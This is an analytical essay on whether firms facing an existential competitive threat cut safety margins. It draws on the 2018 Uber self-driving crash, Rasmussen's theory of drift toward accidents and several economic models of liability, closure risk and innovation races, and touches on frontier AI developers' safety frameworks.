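# Does existential competitive threat push incumbent firms to cut safety margins?

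## What would show that a competitive threat made a firm less safe?

In August 2016 Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, called self-driving cars "existential" for the business. If a rival fielded them first, he told the journalist Biz Carson in *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, "then Uber is no longer a thing." In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The order of these events doesn't show whether fear of competition led to the death.

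Safety researchers have long suspected that a company whose managers think a new technology is about to wipe it out will hurry, and will cut testing, staff and backup equipment to do so. The same suspicion is common in writing about artificial intelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments" when speed brings a decisive advantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It says that competition does not invariably reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable product can change the outcome, and that anyone who claims an effect on safety margins has to establish it in the particular setting. That caution seems like the right starting point, because economic theory gives reasons both to expect the effect and to doubt it, and theory cannot replace evidence about what firms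 actually did.

### Who counts as threatened

An incumbent is a firm with an established business that a new technology or a rival could take away. Incumbents can be young. Uber was about five years old when Kalanick told a conference audience that the company could itself be disrupted if it got self-driving cars wrong, according to Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick says Uber needs self-driving cars*.

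An existential competitive threat is a rival or technology that the firm's decision-makers believe could end the firm or its main business. Losing a few points of market share does not qualify. The definition is based on belief because managers act on the danger as they see it, even if their forecast later proves wrong.

Managers' beliefs differ and change over time, so the evidence should show who held a belief and when. Fortune (2016) reported both Kalanick's view and that of Jeff Holden, Uber's head of product, who thought the company might not have to be first but would do badly if it came late. By April 2019, when Uber filed to sell shares to the public, it sounded less alarmed. In the filing, Uber predicted a long period of "hybrid autonomy" with human drivers still at work, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019), although it also warned that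 rivals without drivers to pay could slash their prices. Anyone judging a decision from 2017 needs to know what managers believed in 2017. A chief executive may also call a technology existential to rouse staff or impress investors, and Kalanick gave his interview on the day Uber announced its first self-driving rides for the public. Private documents and spending are probably better evidence of fear than public statements.

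Several other conditions can be mistaken for an existential threat, including an increase in the number of rivals. A market can fill with competitors without threatening any firm's survival, and two firms in the same market can judge the threat differently. Uber's managers saw a winner-takes-all fight, Fortune reported, while Lyft, its main US rival, argued that the market had room for more than one company. Measuring threat by counting competitors would give the two firms much the same score.

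Financial distress means trouble paying debts or funding operations. Competition may cause it, but so may a lawsuit, a bad acquisition or a rise in interest rates. A firm can also face a competitive threat while it has plenty of money. On the day of Kalanick's interview, Uber announced a $300 million deal with the carmaker Volvo and the purchase of Otto, a startup working on self-driving trucks. A distressed firm may skip maintenance because it cannot pay for it, while a threatened firm with cash is more likely to run short of time, and lending it more money would not obviously help.

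A unit-level threat is the danger that a firm's own management will close a division, whatever happens to the firm. The people who run a research division can lose their project at a company that is in no danger, while top managers who believe a technology will decide the firm's survival may protect the division working on it more than any other. From outside, the resulting cut could look the same under either kind of threat, such as a team dropping a month of testing to meet a date. But if the date came from an internal budget review rather than a rival's launch, the rival's disappearance might change nothing. The two threats can also combine, as when top managers worried about a rival tell a division to show progress by summer or close. An investigator would then need evidence that the rival prompted the ultimatum and that the ultimatum prompted the cut. Uber's test cars belonged to a unit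 of this kind, the Advanced Technologies Group, so the distinction matters for interpreting the Tempe crash.

### Why a thinner margin is hard to see

A safety margin is protection beyond what normal operation needs, such as a backup system, an extra worker, more testing time, or a limit set well short of danger. An engineer can calculate the margin of a footbridge that could bear 30 tonnes but will never carry more than 10.

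Removing a safety margin does not change normal operation, because normal operation does not use the margin. Suppose a fleet of test vehicles needs a backup once every 100,000 miles on average, and managers remove it. Over the next 10,000 miles, there is about a 90% chance that its absence causes no trouble. The managers will then have saved money and seen no harm, which they may well take as proof that the backup was unnecessary.

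Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offers a general theory of this sort of drift. It describes work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which control is lost and accidents become likely. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, so work tends to move toward the limit of acceptable performance. "Safety culture" campaigns counter this by leading people to treat some line short of the true limit as the boundary. Rasmussen called the distance between the two the "error margin".

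That distance can shrink without anyone inside the organization noticing. In analyzing the capsizing of a ferry at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, Rasmussen mapped separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and crew working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to run their own part of the operation cheaply, and none could judge how much protection the others had already used up. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen concluded that firms adapting to competition need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

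Outsiders usually know less about a firm's safety record than the firm does. Federal officials investigating the Tempe death learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor, involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

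Immature products can also confuse the question, because they fail often whether or not anyone has cut safety margins. Automated driving is a good example. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human steering or braking. During tests, a safety operator, or safety driver, sits in the car and must take over when the system fails. Engineers call each such handover a disengagement. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes by itself when a collision is imminent.

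*Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) relays figures from internal documents showing that humans had to take over from Uber's system about once every 0.8 miles in one week of March 2017. Waymo, Google's self-driving spinoff, had reported about one disengagement every 5,000 miles in California for 2016. The gap reflects how far Uber's software had to go, and partly how hard the streets of Pittsburgh are to drive. It does not measure the safety margin, because a car that errs every mile but has alert people on board and working emergency brakes can be safer to test than a car that errs every thousand miles without them.

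The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, made the same distinction after the Tempe crash. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) treats failures of a developmental system as expected, so the danger depends on the system's backups. It faults Uber's unit for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it, which "removed a layer of safety redundancy".

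An immature product and a cut safety margin are even harder to tell apart at AI companies. A frontier AI developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its safety margin consists largely of evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and the time and staff to run them. Safeguards on the finished model add to the margin, ideally in several independent layers so that one can fail without harm, which engineers call defense in depth. Many developers publish a safety policy, often called a frontier AI safety framework, that commits them to specified protections once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Some of these policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without them. Discussions of these policies also refer to marginal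 risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The developer may also publish a model card or system card, which describes the model and often includes its test results.

None of this yields a number like the footbridge's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that mature safety-critical industries often work to measurable reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behavior. If a company halves its testing time, neither it nor its critics can measure how much its safety margin shrank. The report also found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and the companies publish little. California's SB 53 and similar laws have begun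 to require more disclosure.

### Four tests

A convincing case would pass four tests. Outsiders can see so little of what happens inside a firm that showing an executive was frightened and an accident followed is not enough.

1. Timing: decision-makers felt the threat before they made the decision.
2. Gain: the change bought speed or savings.
3. Records: documents or testimony link the threat to the change.
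4. Comparison: neither other explanations nor the behavior of comparable unthreatened firms can account for the change.

Some tests are easier to pass than others. When managers talk about rivals for years, almost any decision will pass the timing test, so passing is weak evidence that the threat mattered, although failing still rules out the threat as a cause. The gain test excludes plain blunders, because it is hard to see how competition could have motivated a change that made a product more dangerous but saved neither time nor money.

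Unlike timing, records are better at supporting the claim than at ruling it out. Managers seldom write down that they are skipping a test because a rival is close, so a memo saying so is strong evidence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of innocence. Comparison with other firms is the hardest test to pass. If, as Rasmussen's theory holds, ordinary cost pressure wears down safety margins nearly everywhere, we would expect a threatened firm's margins to be worn even without the threat. The claim therefore requires evidence that they wore down more than usual.

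An invented case shows how a firm can meet some of these tests and fail others. A long-established maker of hospital ventilators learns in March that a startup has a cheaper device that could make its own unsaleable. In June it cuts endurance testing of its next model from twelve weeks to six and brings the launch forward. The shorter test misses slow corrosion in a valve, so the safety margin has shrunk. The case passes on timing and on gain. But the minutes of the June meeting mention only a new test rig that runs twice as many cycles a day, so the case fails on records. It also fails on comparison, because a ventilator maker abroad, shielded from the startup by import rules, buys the same rig that year and also cuts its testing to six weeks. The most likely cause of the cut is therefore the rig. If the minutes had included a line such as "we cannot launch after them", the case would have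 passed on records, but the foreign firm would still count against the claim.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by using experiments and mathematical models instead of studying real firms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose between options called Safe and Unsafe, so researchers did not have to infer their choices. A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals choose between speed and safety while competing to finish first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits one such model, published by Armstrong and co-authors in 2016, with showing how the value of finishing first can weaken safety incentives. Such work can show that a competitive threat can lead to safety cuts, but determining whether one did so at a particular company still requires records and comparison.

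### The careful firms that leave no file

Detailed cases are subject to selection bias. Journalists, courts and investigators go through a company's papers after something has gone badly wrong, so threatened firms that stayed careful rarely enter the literature.

Rasmussen drew on court reports from several disasters, including the Zeebrugge ferry, the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, and the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. He attributed them to a systematic drift toward accidents under cost pressure "in an aggressive, competitive environment". Because these cases are all disasters, they can't show how many organizations faced the same pressure and kept their safety margins. Chernobyl also fits the description poorly, because it was a state power station in a planned economy, with no rival about to take its business. If the same drift happened there, something other than competition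 can cause it.

Hindsight is another problem. Rasmussen noted that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is always easy to find someone who broke one. The same is probably true of safety margins. If investigators searched a firm with a clean record as thoroughly as one where someone had died, they would likely find some dropped tests and reduced crews there too.

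Hypothetical numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose 20 of 100 threatened firms cut their safety margins, and that a firm has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident if it cuts and a 1 percent chance if it doesn't. On average, the firms that cut would have 2 accidents and the others 0.8. Someone who studied only the accidents would find that about seven in ten happened at firms that had cut, and might conclude that most threatened firms cut, when four in five did not. If 20 of every 100 unthreatened firms also cut their margins, the threat would have had no effect, but about seven in ten accidents at threatened firms would still have happened at firms that cut.

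A collection of disasters can overstate how common it is for firms to cut safety margins and still miss most of the firms that did. In the same example, 18 of the 20 firms that cut have no accident, on average, so they are left out along with the careful ones. For a single case, researchers can look for threatened firms in the same industry that had no accident and check what those firms did with their margins. Statistical studies of a whole industry reduce the bias further, but they often have to use counts of competitors and accidents, which are rough substitutes for how threatened a firm feels and how large its safety margin is.

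## Why might a firm that fears for its survival spend less on safety?

The simplest reason to expect a firm that fears closure to cut safety margins is that it may not survive to pay the full cost of a workplace injury, which is spread over years. Stopped production and broken equipment cost the firm money immediately, but insurance premiums rise later, legal claims take time to settle, and customers who hear about the accident may leave. McManus and Schaur (2014), in *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, built a theory on this point to explain why injuries might rise at American factories facing Chinese imports.

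### The cost of harm to a firm that may close

In the model, a manager divides a fixed amount of time between monitoring workers so they work harder and keeping them safe. More monitoring raises output today but leaves less time for safety, so more people get hurt. The manager has to weigh the extra output against what the injuries will cost later.

Suppose that just after an injury the costs run at c dollars a year. They fade at a yearly rate f, as claims close and customers forget. The interest rate is r, which makes a bill due later weigh less than one due now. The firm closes at a yearly rate q. The expected cost of the injury, C, is then

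C = c / (r + q + f)

The formula multiplies the bill for each future year by three factors and adds up the results. For a bill due t years from now, fading reduces the amount by a factor of e^(−ft), interest reduces its present value by e^(−rt), and the chance that the firm is still there to pay is e^(−qt). The closure rate q enters in the same way as the interest rate r, so a firm that expects to close weighs future harm as a very impatient investor would.

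With interest at 5%, fading at 20% and a closure rate of 2% a year, the rates sum to 0.27, and the injury's expected cost to the firm is about 3.7 times c. If the closure rate rises to 50%, the sum becomes 0.75 and the expected cost falls by about 64%, to about 1.3 times c, although the worker is just as badly hurt. A firm with a 50% closure rate has an expected life of two years and about a 39% chance of closing within the next twelve months. A smaller rise in the closure rate, from 2% to 10%, lowers the expected cost by about 23%.

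McManus and Schaur show that as the closure rate rises, the manager monitors more, workers exert more effort, and both output per worker and the frequency of injuries increase. A threatened firm could therefore look better run in its accounts while becoming more dangerous to work for.

The result assumes that wages stay fixed in the short run, for example because workers don't notice the added danger, though McManus and Schaur report that the predictions still hold when pay adjusts to risk. It also assumes that the whole cost of an injury comes in the future. Immediate costs, such as a day's lost production, hardly shrink when the closure rate rises, and a firm that needs every shipment may care about them more than most firms do.

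The value of q may also differ between managers and the company they work for. McManus and Schaur remark that a manager's concern for workers may last only as long as the manager's job at the firm. When only one unit is threatened, its managers could reason as if q were 50% and discount the costs of any harm, even though the parent company is in no danger and would still have to pay them.

### When the cut itself buys survival

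In McManus and Schaur's model, nothing the manager does changes the chance that the firm closes, although they write in their introduction that struggling firms extend their lives by raising productivity in ways that cause more injuries. The model therefore leaves out what is probably the stronger motive for cutting safety, which is to keep the firm alive. A manager who fears a rival's launch might skip a month of testing because it could help the firm survive.

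With that motive added, a manager gains by cutting a safeguard when

M + bV > a(C + kSV)

where

- M is the money the cut saves now;
- b is the amount by which the cut raises the firm's chance of surviving the competition;
- V is what survival is worth to the person deciding;
- a is the amount by which the cut raises the chance of a serious accident;
- C is the expected cost of an accident that the firm outlives, from the formula above;
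- k is the chance that an accident closes the firm by itself;
- S is the chance that the firm would survive the competition without the cut.

S appears on the right because an accident can destroy only a future that the firm still had. (The inequality assumes that serious accidents are rare, so it ignores products of small probabilities.)

Suppose a safety cut saves $1 million and raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. Half of all such accidents would close the firm, and survival is worth $500 million. Suppose also that the closure rate is 2% a year for a secure firm and 50% a year for a threatened one. If the contest with the rival lasts about 2.4 years, the secure firm has roughly a 95% chance of surviving it and the threatened firm roughly a 30% chance. If an accident initially costs $10.8 million a year, then with the interest and fading rates used above, C is $40 million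 for the secure firm and $14.4 million for the threatened one.

The right-hand side is $2.8 million for the secure firm and $0.9 million for the threatened firm, so the $1 million saving alone justifies the cut for the threatened firm but not for the secure one. If the cut also raises the threatened firm's chance of survival by two percentage points, the gain rises to $11 million.

The argument therefore depends mostly on b, the quantity that managers are least able to measure. A product rushed to market may fail and lower the firm's chances of survival. The size of b also depends on whether rivals make the same cut, a question studied using AI race models. But a secure firm can hardly improve its chances of survival, so even a manager who is wildly optimistic about what haste can achieve would have little reason to rush.

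### Losses that fall on other people

A firm that stays open may also escape some of the cost of the harm it causes, because it is too poor to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000 because a court can take only $30,000. The socially best level of care x minimizes x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. A risk-neutral injurer who is liable for any accident but whose assets y are smaller than h minimizes x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care. Shavell also considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may be wrong to build the plant at all, and may skimp on safety once it does.

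The injurer with $30,000 has little reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for the $70,000 that the injurer was never going to lose. A law can require coverage, and Shavell finds that this restores proper care if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance reduces care further, because the injurer no longer stands to lose even the $30,000.

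Shavell's argument adds that a firm can lose no more than its assets. McManus and Schaur borrow the term "judgment proof" for a firm that may be gone before it faces the consequences of cutting safety. The term fits well when those consequences are lost customers and higher premiums, but less well when they are court judgments, because a solvent company that winds down an obsolete business generally still has to pay the people it has injured, at least those who have come forward by then. An incumbent with billions in the bank and a technology that will be worthless in five years is therefore judgment-proof in only a limited sense, unless it might cause more harm than it could pay for.

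Poor firms don't always take less care. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that if injurers dislike risk, some who could not pay in full for an accident will spend more on care than some who could. Paying for care with money also changes a firm's incentives. Shavell modeled care as effort, but noted that money spent on care would leave less to pay out after an accident. When a nearly insolvent firm buys a backup system, it is therefore partly spending money that victims would otherwise collect after an accident, so the backup costs its owners less than its full price.

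Whether care costs money can change which legal rule works better. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if its care fell short of a legal standard. Shavell found that negligence gives poor firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. But according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability produces more care when care costs money.

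Gambling for resurrection is a more active kind of risk-taking. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) is the usual source for the logic, though the name came later. It examined how owners with limited liability behave once they have borrowed. Suppose a firm owes $100 million and its assets will be worth $60 million if it carries on as before, leaving the owners with nothing. They could instead rush out a new product that has a 20% chance of making the firm worth $150 million and an 80% chance of leaving it worth $20 million. On average, the gamble reduces the firm's value by $14 million. The owners still expect to gain $10 million, because they keep the $50 million surplus if it succeeds, while the lenders' expected repayment falls from $60 million to $36 million.

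The judgment-proof problem makes a firm indifferent to part of the harm it causes, whereas here the owners prefer the riskier course even though it is worse on average. This argument depends on debt, or on someone else who absorbs the loss, because the shareholders of an incumbent with plenty of cash and no loans would pay for a failed gamble themselves. Lenders also anticipate the danger, and they can charge more or write limits into the loan. A pedestrian or a neighbor of the plant has no contract with the firm that could offer similar protection.

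A chief executive might gamble on safety even if the company has no debt, feeling that closing after a scandal is no worse than closing quietly. But the scandal usually does matter to the executive, who will want another job. Shavell also points out that the fear of prison can deter people who have too few assets to be deterred by liability.

### Why a threatened firm might take more care

Unsafe conduct normally costs a firm money by damaging its reputation, even when no court is involved. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) describes a model from *Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2013) in which customers cannot see how safe a product is before they buy it. They start out trusting the firm, and after an accident they stop buying for just long enough to make skimping on safety unprofitable. Daughety and Reinganum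 explain that liability lets customers deter the firm with a shorter boycott.

The threat of a boycott does less to deter a firm from skimping on safety when the firm is likely to close anyway, because a boycott takes away only future profits. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year and could save $3 million by skimping once, but doing so would raise the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, and after an accident its customers would never return. With interest at 5% and an annual closure rate of 2%, its future profits are worth about $143 million, so skimping costs it $14 million on average. At a closure rate of 50%, those profits are worth only $18 million. Skimping then costs $1.8 million on average, less than the $3 million it saves, even though a permanent boycott is the heaviest penalty customers can impose.

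Liability can still give a firm a reason to spend on safety when it doubts its long-term survival. A firm that has the money to pay claims, or insurance priced according to its precautions, pays for an accident even if it doesn't expect to be in business in ten years, provided the claim arrives before it closes. This is one reason to expect less corner-cutting at rich threatened firms than at poor ones.

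The best argument that a threatened firm will be careful is that an accident could close it. A strong company can often survive a disaster that would close a weak one, because it has cash, loyal customers and some goodwill with regulators. In the inequality, this makes k, the chance that an accident closes the firm, higher for the threatened firm. Suppose k is 10% for the secure firm and 60% for the threatened one. The share of V that an accident puts at risk, which is k times S, is then 9.5% for the secure firm and 18% for the threatened one. With the other numbers from the earlier example, and a cut that doesn't improve the firm's chance of survival, the right-hand side becomes $0.88 million for the secure firm and $1.04 million for the threatened firm, so only the secure firm makes the $1 million cut.

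A plausible change in one number can therefore reverse the effect. But the reversal would disappear if the cut raised the threatened firm's chance of survival by even a hundredth of a percentage point, because that would be worth another $50,000. And a firm whose chance of survival has dropped to 10% can lose at most a tenth of V to an accident, even if any accident would put it out of business. Fear for survival seems most likely to make a firm careful when its survival is uncertain but still reasonably likely, and when haste would gain it little.

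### Whether buyers can see the danger

All of this concerns a firm that might close, but economists have done more work on ordinary competition, in which rivals take sales from each other and no firm's survival is in doubt. Their models matter here because a threatened incumbent also faces ordinary competition, and some of these models predict that competition makes products safer.

In the traditional model, which Daughety and Reinganum use as their baseline, competition has no effect on safety. Each unit of a safer product costs more to make and does less harm. The firm bears the full cost of that harm even if the law doesn't make it compensate injured customers, because customers who understand the risk then subtract the expected harm from the price they are willing to pay. The firm therefore picks the level of safety that minimizes production cost plus expected harm per unit, and that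 level doesn't depend on the number of rivals.

The result changes when safety requires up-front spending on design and testing, because the firm recovers that expense across all its sales. With more firms in the market, each sells less and so has less reason to invest. In a similar model in *Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers* (Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais, 2024), a firm's safety level is directly proportional to its output. An incumbent that expects a new technology to take half its customers would therefore have reason to spend less on safety even without panic or haste, and an investigator could easily mistake that cut for an effect of fear.

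Competition can also become tougher because products grow more alike. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, this first lowers safety and then raises it. A firm that invests in safety has lower costs per unit, counting the harm, and so sells more. Rivals who see the investment cut back their own output, which *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* calls the "business-stealing" effect. This effect strengthens as products become closer substitutes. With two firms, their equations imply that the return on a little extra safety falls by about 16% as the products go from unrelated to roughly two-thirds of the way to perfect substitutes, then partly recovers, ending about 11% below where it started. With enough rivals selling near-identical goods, firms may even spend more on safety than a planner maximizing social welfare would choose.

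Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, reach a different answer about similar products. In their model, firms benefit from safety through their reputation. When products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation protects less profit, so firms have less reason to maintain it. The effect of extra rivals is less clear. They reduce the value of a reputation, but an earlier working paper (Chen and Hua, 2015) found that they also reduce what a firm saves by skimping on safety. In the published version, the gain from skimping can rise or fall. Chen and Hua call the relationship "subtle, depending on how competition is measured."

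Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether rivals and customers can observe a firm's investment in safety. The business-stealing motive requires that rivals observe it. Daughety and Reinganum's review covers another model, by Baumann and Friehe, in which neither rivals nor customers can. The business-stealing motive disappears there, and firms invest too little. In the traditional model, if customers can't observe safety and the firm has no liability, the firm spends nothing on safety and sensible customers expect this.

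Customers can't reliably judge safety from prices and advertising. *Everybody Out of the Pool* models firms that quote prices and make safety claims before anyone buys. If the law only partly compensates customers, they may learn nothing from either across a wide range of safety levels. Customers also misjudge risks they know about. Cosnita-Langlais and colleagues think customers probably underestimate risks in many industries, with vaccines as an exception, and without liability this underestimation further lowers the reward for safety.

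Buyers usually cannot see a safety margin. They can compare crash ratings or count airbags, but they cannot know how many weeks a company spent on endurance tests or how many people it put in a test vehicle. A threatened incumbent could therefore compete hard on the kinds of safety buyers can see, where its established name gives it an edge over a startup, and still cut back on testing.

### Who gets hurt, and how soon

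Customers can push down the price of an unsafe product by refusing to buy it, but bystanders can't, so the firm bears the cost of hurting them only as far as the law makes it pay. Daughety and Reinganum find that when bystanders bear uncompensated losses, firms provide too little safety even in the simple setting where safety adds only to the cost of each unit. Workers are in between, since they can demand more pay for dangerous work if they know about the danger and have other job options.

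The timing of an accident's costs matters at least as much. Suppose the costs come quickly and fade at 300% a year, so that the firm has paid about 95% of them within twelve months. Under the survival formula, raising the closure rate from 2% to 50% then lowers the expected cost by only about 14%. If the harm instead stays hidden for five years and the costs then fade at the original 20% a year, as might happen with a slow-acting chemical, the same rise lowers the expected cost by about 97%.

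If a firm is cutting safety because it fears for its survival, we would expect the cuts to be uneven. The firm would keep safeguards against an accident that would stop next month's launch, but cut protection against harm to outsiders that would surface years later. A firm that cuts both equally is probably just short of money.

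## Do threatened incumbents speed up, freeze or withdraw?

Many threatened firms don't hurry to launch anything. They carry on as before, buy the rival, or leave the market, as several car makers did with self-driving cars. Skipping a month of testing helps a firm survive only if it is hurrying to launch. Haste is the most direct way a threat leads firms to cut safety margins, so it matters which incumbents hurry. Economists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly by asking who has the strongest incentive to invest in a new technology. Researchers who study how managers behave have worked on the question separately and sometimes reach different conclusions.

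### The incumbent's old profits

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a cheaper production process is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − p million units a year at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging $80 and earns $400 million a year. If a new process cuts the unit cost to $50, the monopolist charges $75 and earns $625 million, a gain of $225 million a year.

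In a competitive industry the price starts at $60. The inventor can charge producers a $10 royalty on each of the 40 million units they sell, for a total of $400 million. The monopolist's incentive is smaller because part of the new profit only replaces profit it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Arrow's monopolist is secure because nobody else can invent in its market. He treated a monopoly that newcomers could break into with their own inventions as closer to competition, so his result has little direct bearing on a threatened incumbent. The replacement effect is also proportionally weaker for major inventions. If the new process cuts the cost to $10, the monopolist gains $1,625 million and the inventor $2,025 million, which makes the inventor's incentive 25% larger, compared with 78% larger for the $50 process. For new products, as opposed to cheaper ways of making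 old ones, *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that even a secure monopolist can have the stronger incentive.

### What the incumbent stands to lose

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that an incumbent has more to lose from a newcomer's success than the newcomer has to gain. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, explain that two competing firms together usually earn less than one monopolist, so the monopolist will pay more to keep its monopoly than the newcomer will pay to enter the market.

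Suppose a newcomer gets the $50 process while the incumbent still has the $60 one. If each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given, the newcomer earns $400 million a year and the incumbent $100 million. Winning is therefore worth $400 million a year to the newcomer and $525 million to the incumbent, which would earn $625 million if it won. The threat of entry more than doubles the incumbent's incentive, which was $225 million when it was secure.

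Griffith and Van Reenen describe their earlier work with Richard Blundell on British firms, which found that an innovation raised a firm's stock market value much more if the firm already had a large market share. That fits the idea that dominant firms gain most from innovating before a rival does, although it doesn't show that they hurried.

A threatened incumbent with enough cash may be able to let other firms rush and then buy the winner, unless a competition authority blocks the purchase. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If firms can trade patents, newcomers who are better at research always win the race, and the incumbent does not need to outspend them. Griffith and Van Reenen observe that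 investors in startups now often plan on a sale to a large technology company.

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the firm prepared to spend more is certain to get the technology. Jennifer Reinganum, replying in 1983, assumed that spending only improves a firm's chance of making the discovery soon. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds, and its own success would end them early. If the invention is radical enough to wipe out the old product, the incumbent therefore invests less than the challenger, as Arrow's reasoning would suggest.

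The $10 process is radical in this sense. Its owner would charge $55, so a firm with costs of $60 could not sell anything. Either firm would earn $2,025 million a year if it won and nothing if it lost, so the incumbent no longer has more at stake than the newcomer. The only remaining difference is the $400 million a year that the incumbent earns while it waits.

That income slows the incumbent more the longer its managers expect it to last. At 5% interest, $400 million a year forever is worth $8 billion today. If the risk of a rival ending it is 50% a year, it is worth only about $730 million, because the threat discounts future profits just as the closure rate discounted the cost of future injuries. An incumbent therefore has good reason to wait if it thinks a rival is ten years away, but almost as much reason to hurry as the rival does if it thinks the rival is nearly ready.

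### Level with the rival, or behind it

All of this treats the incumbent as the leading firm. Many threatened incumbents lead in the old business but trail in the technology that might replace it, and their position in the new technology may matter more.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, model industries with two firms each. Either the two have equally good technology or one is a single step ahead. The leader can't get further ahead, because whenever it improves, the laggard copies its previous technology. Firms that are level share some profit by colluding, and Aghion and colleagues measure competition by how little they share.

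Suppose a leader earns 10. Under full collusion, level firms earn 5 each, so moving ahead adds 5. Under fierce competition they earn nothing, so moving ahead adds 10. Tougher competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. A laggard earns nothing in either case, and its immediate reward for catching up falls from 5 to zero as competition gets tougher, although it could still take the lead later.

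The effects on individual firms can be large even when the industry's overall rate of innovation barely changes. Suppose that under full collusion about half of a laggard's rate of catching up comes from free copying. The model's equations then imply that moving from full collusion to none makes level firms innovate about 62% faster and laggards about 40% slower. Over the same move, the industry's overall rate rises by about 4% and then falls by less than 1%.

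That rise and fall is the "inverted U". When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to move ahead, so they stay level most of the time, which is when more competition helps. When competition is fierce, one firm soon breaks away and the laggard is slow to catch up, so industries spend most of their time with a discouraged laggard.

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted each industry's patents per firm, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often, and treated a thinner average profit margin as a sign of more competition. In their preferred estimate, patenting peaks at a margin of about 5%. According to the fitted curve, an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with a 1% margin about 31% fewer.

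Successful innovation can itself reduce competition, which would distort the estimate. To address this, Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatizations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and got nearly the same curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, they again found an inverted U, but the sample was much smaller and the estimates were not statistically significant.

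Later results have been mixed. Hashmi found that competition reduced innovation in American data, according to a review by Griffith and Van Reenen, and suggested that firms in British industries may have been more evenly matched. Correa reanalyzed the 2005 results and found a positive relationship between competition and innovation before 1982, when the United States created a specialist court for patent appeals, and no relationship afterward. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", with the average relationship more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper.

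Work on Spanish firms by Beneito and co-authors comes closest to studying an existential threat. They added the possibility of bankruptcy to the 2005 model, in which a laggard can fall behind but can't go out of business. They found that this possibility gives laggards a reason to innovate that offsets their discouragement. In their data, competition and innovation were positively related.

A laggard's choice to fight or quit probably also depends on whether it can still win. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), a firm that has fallen behind drops out unless it has some way to jump ahead. Fear of extinction alone wouldn't keep such a firm in the race, because more spending would only add to its losses.

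### How managers react to danger

People under threat may not think clearly enough to compare profits and choose the best course, as firms in the economists' models do. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed evidence on individuals, groups and whole organizations and proposed a general tendency they called threat rigidity, in which people under threat take in less information and control passes to fewer people. An organization in this state tends to fall back on what it already knows how to do.

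This would make a threatened incumbent freeze, at least in its methods. But the theory is vague about when the effect appears. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of the research since, DeBode and Mazzei (2025) still call on researchers to clarify which kinds of threat make organizations rigid and under what conditions.

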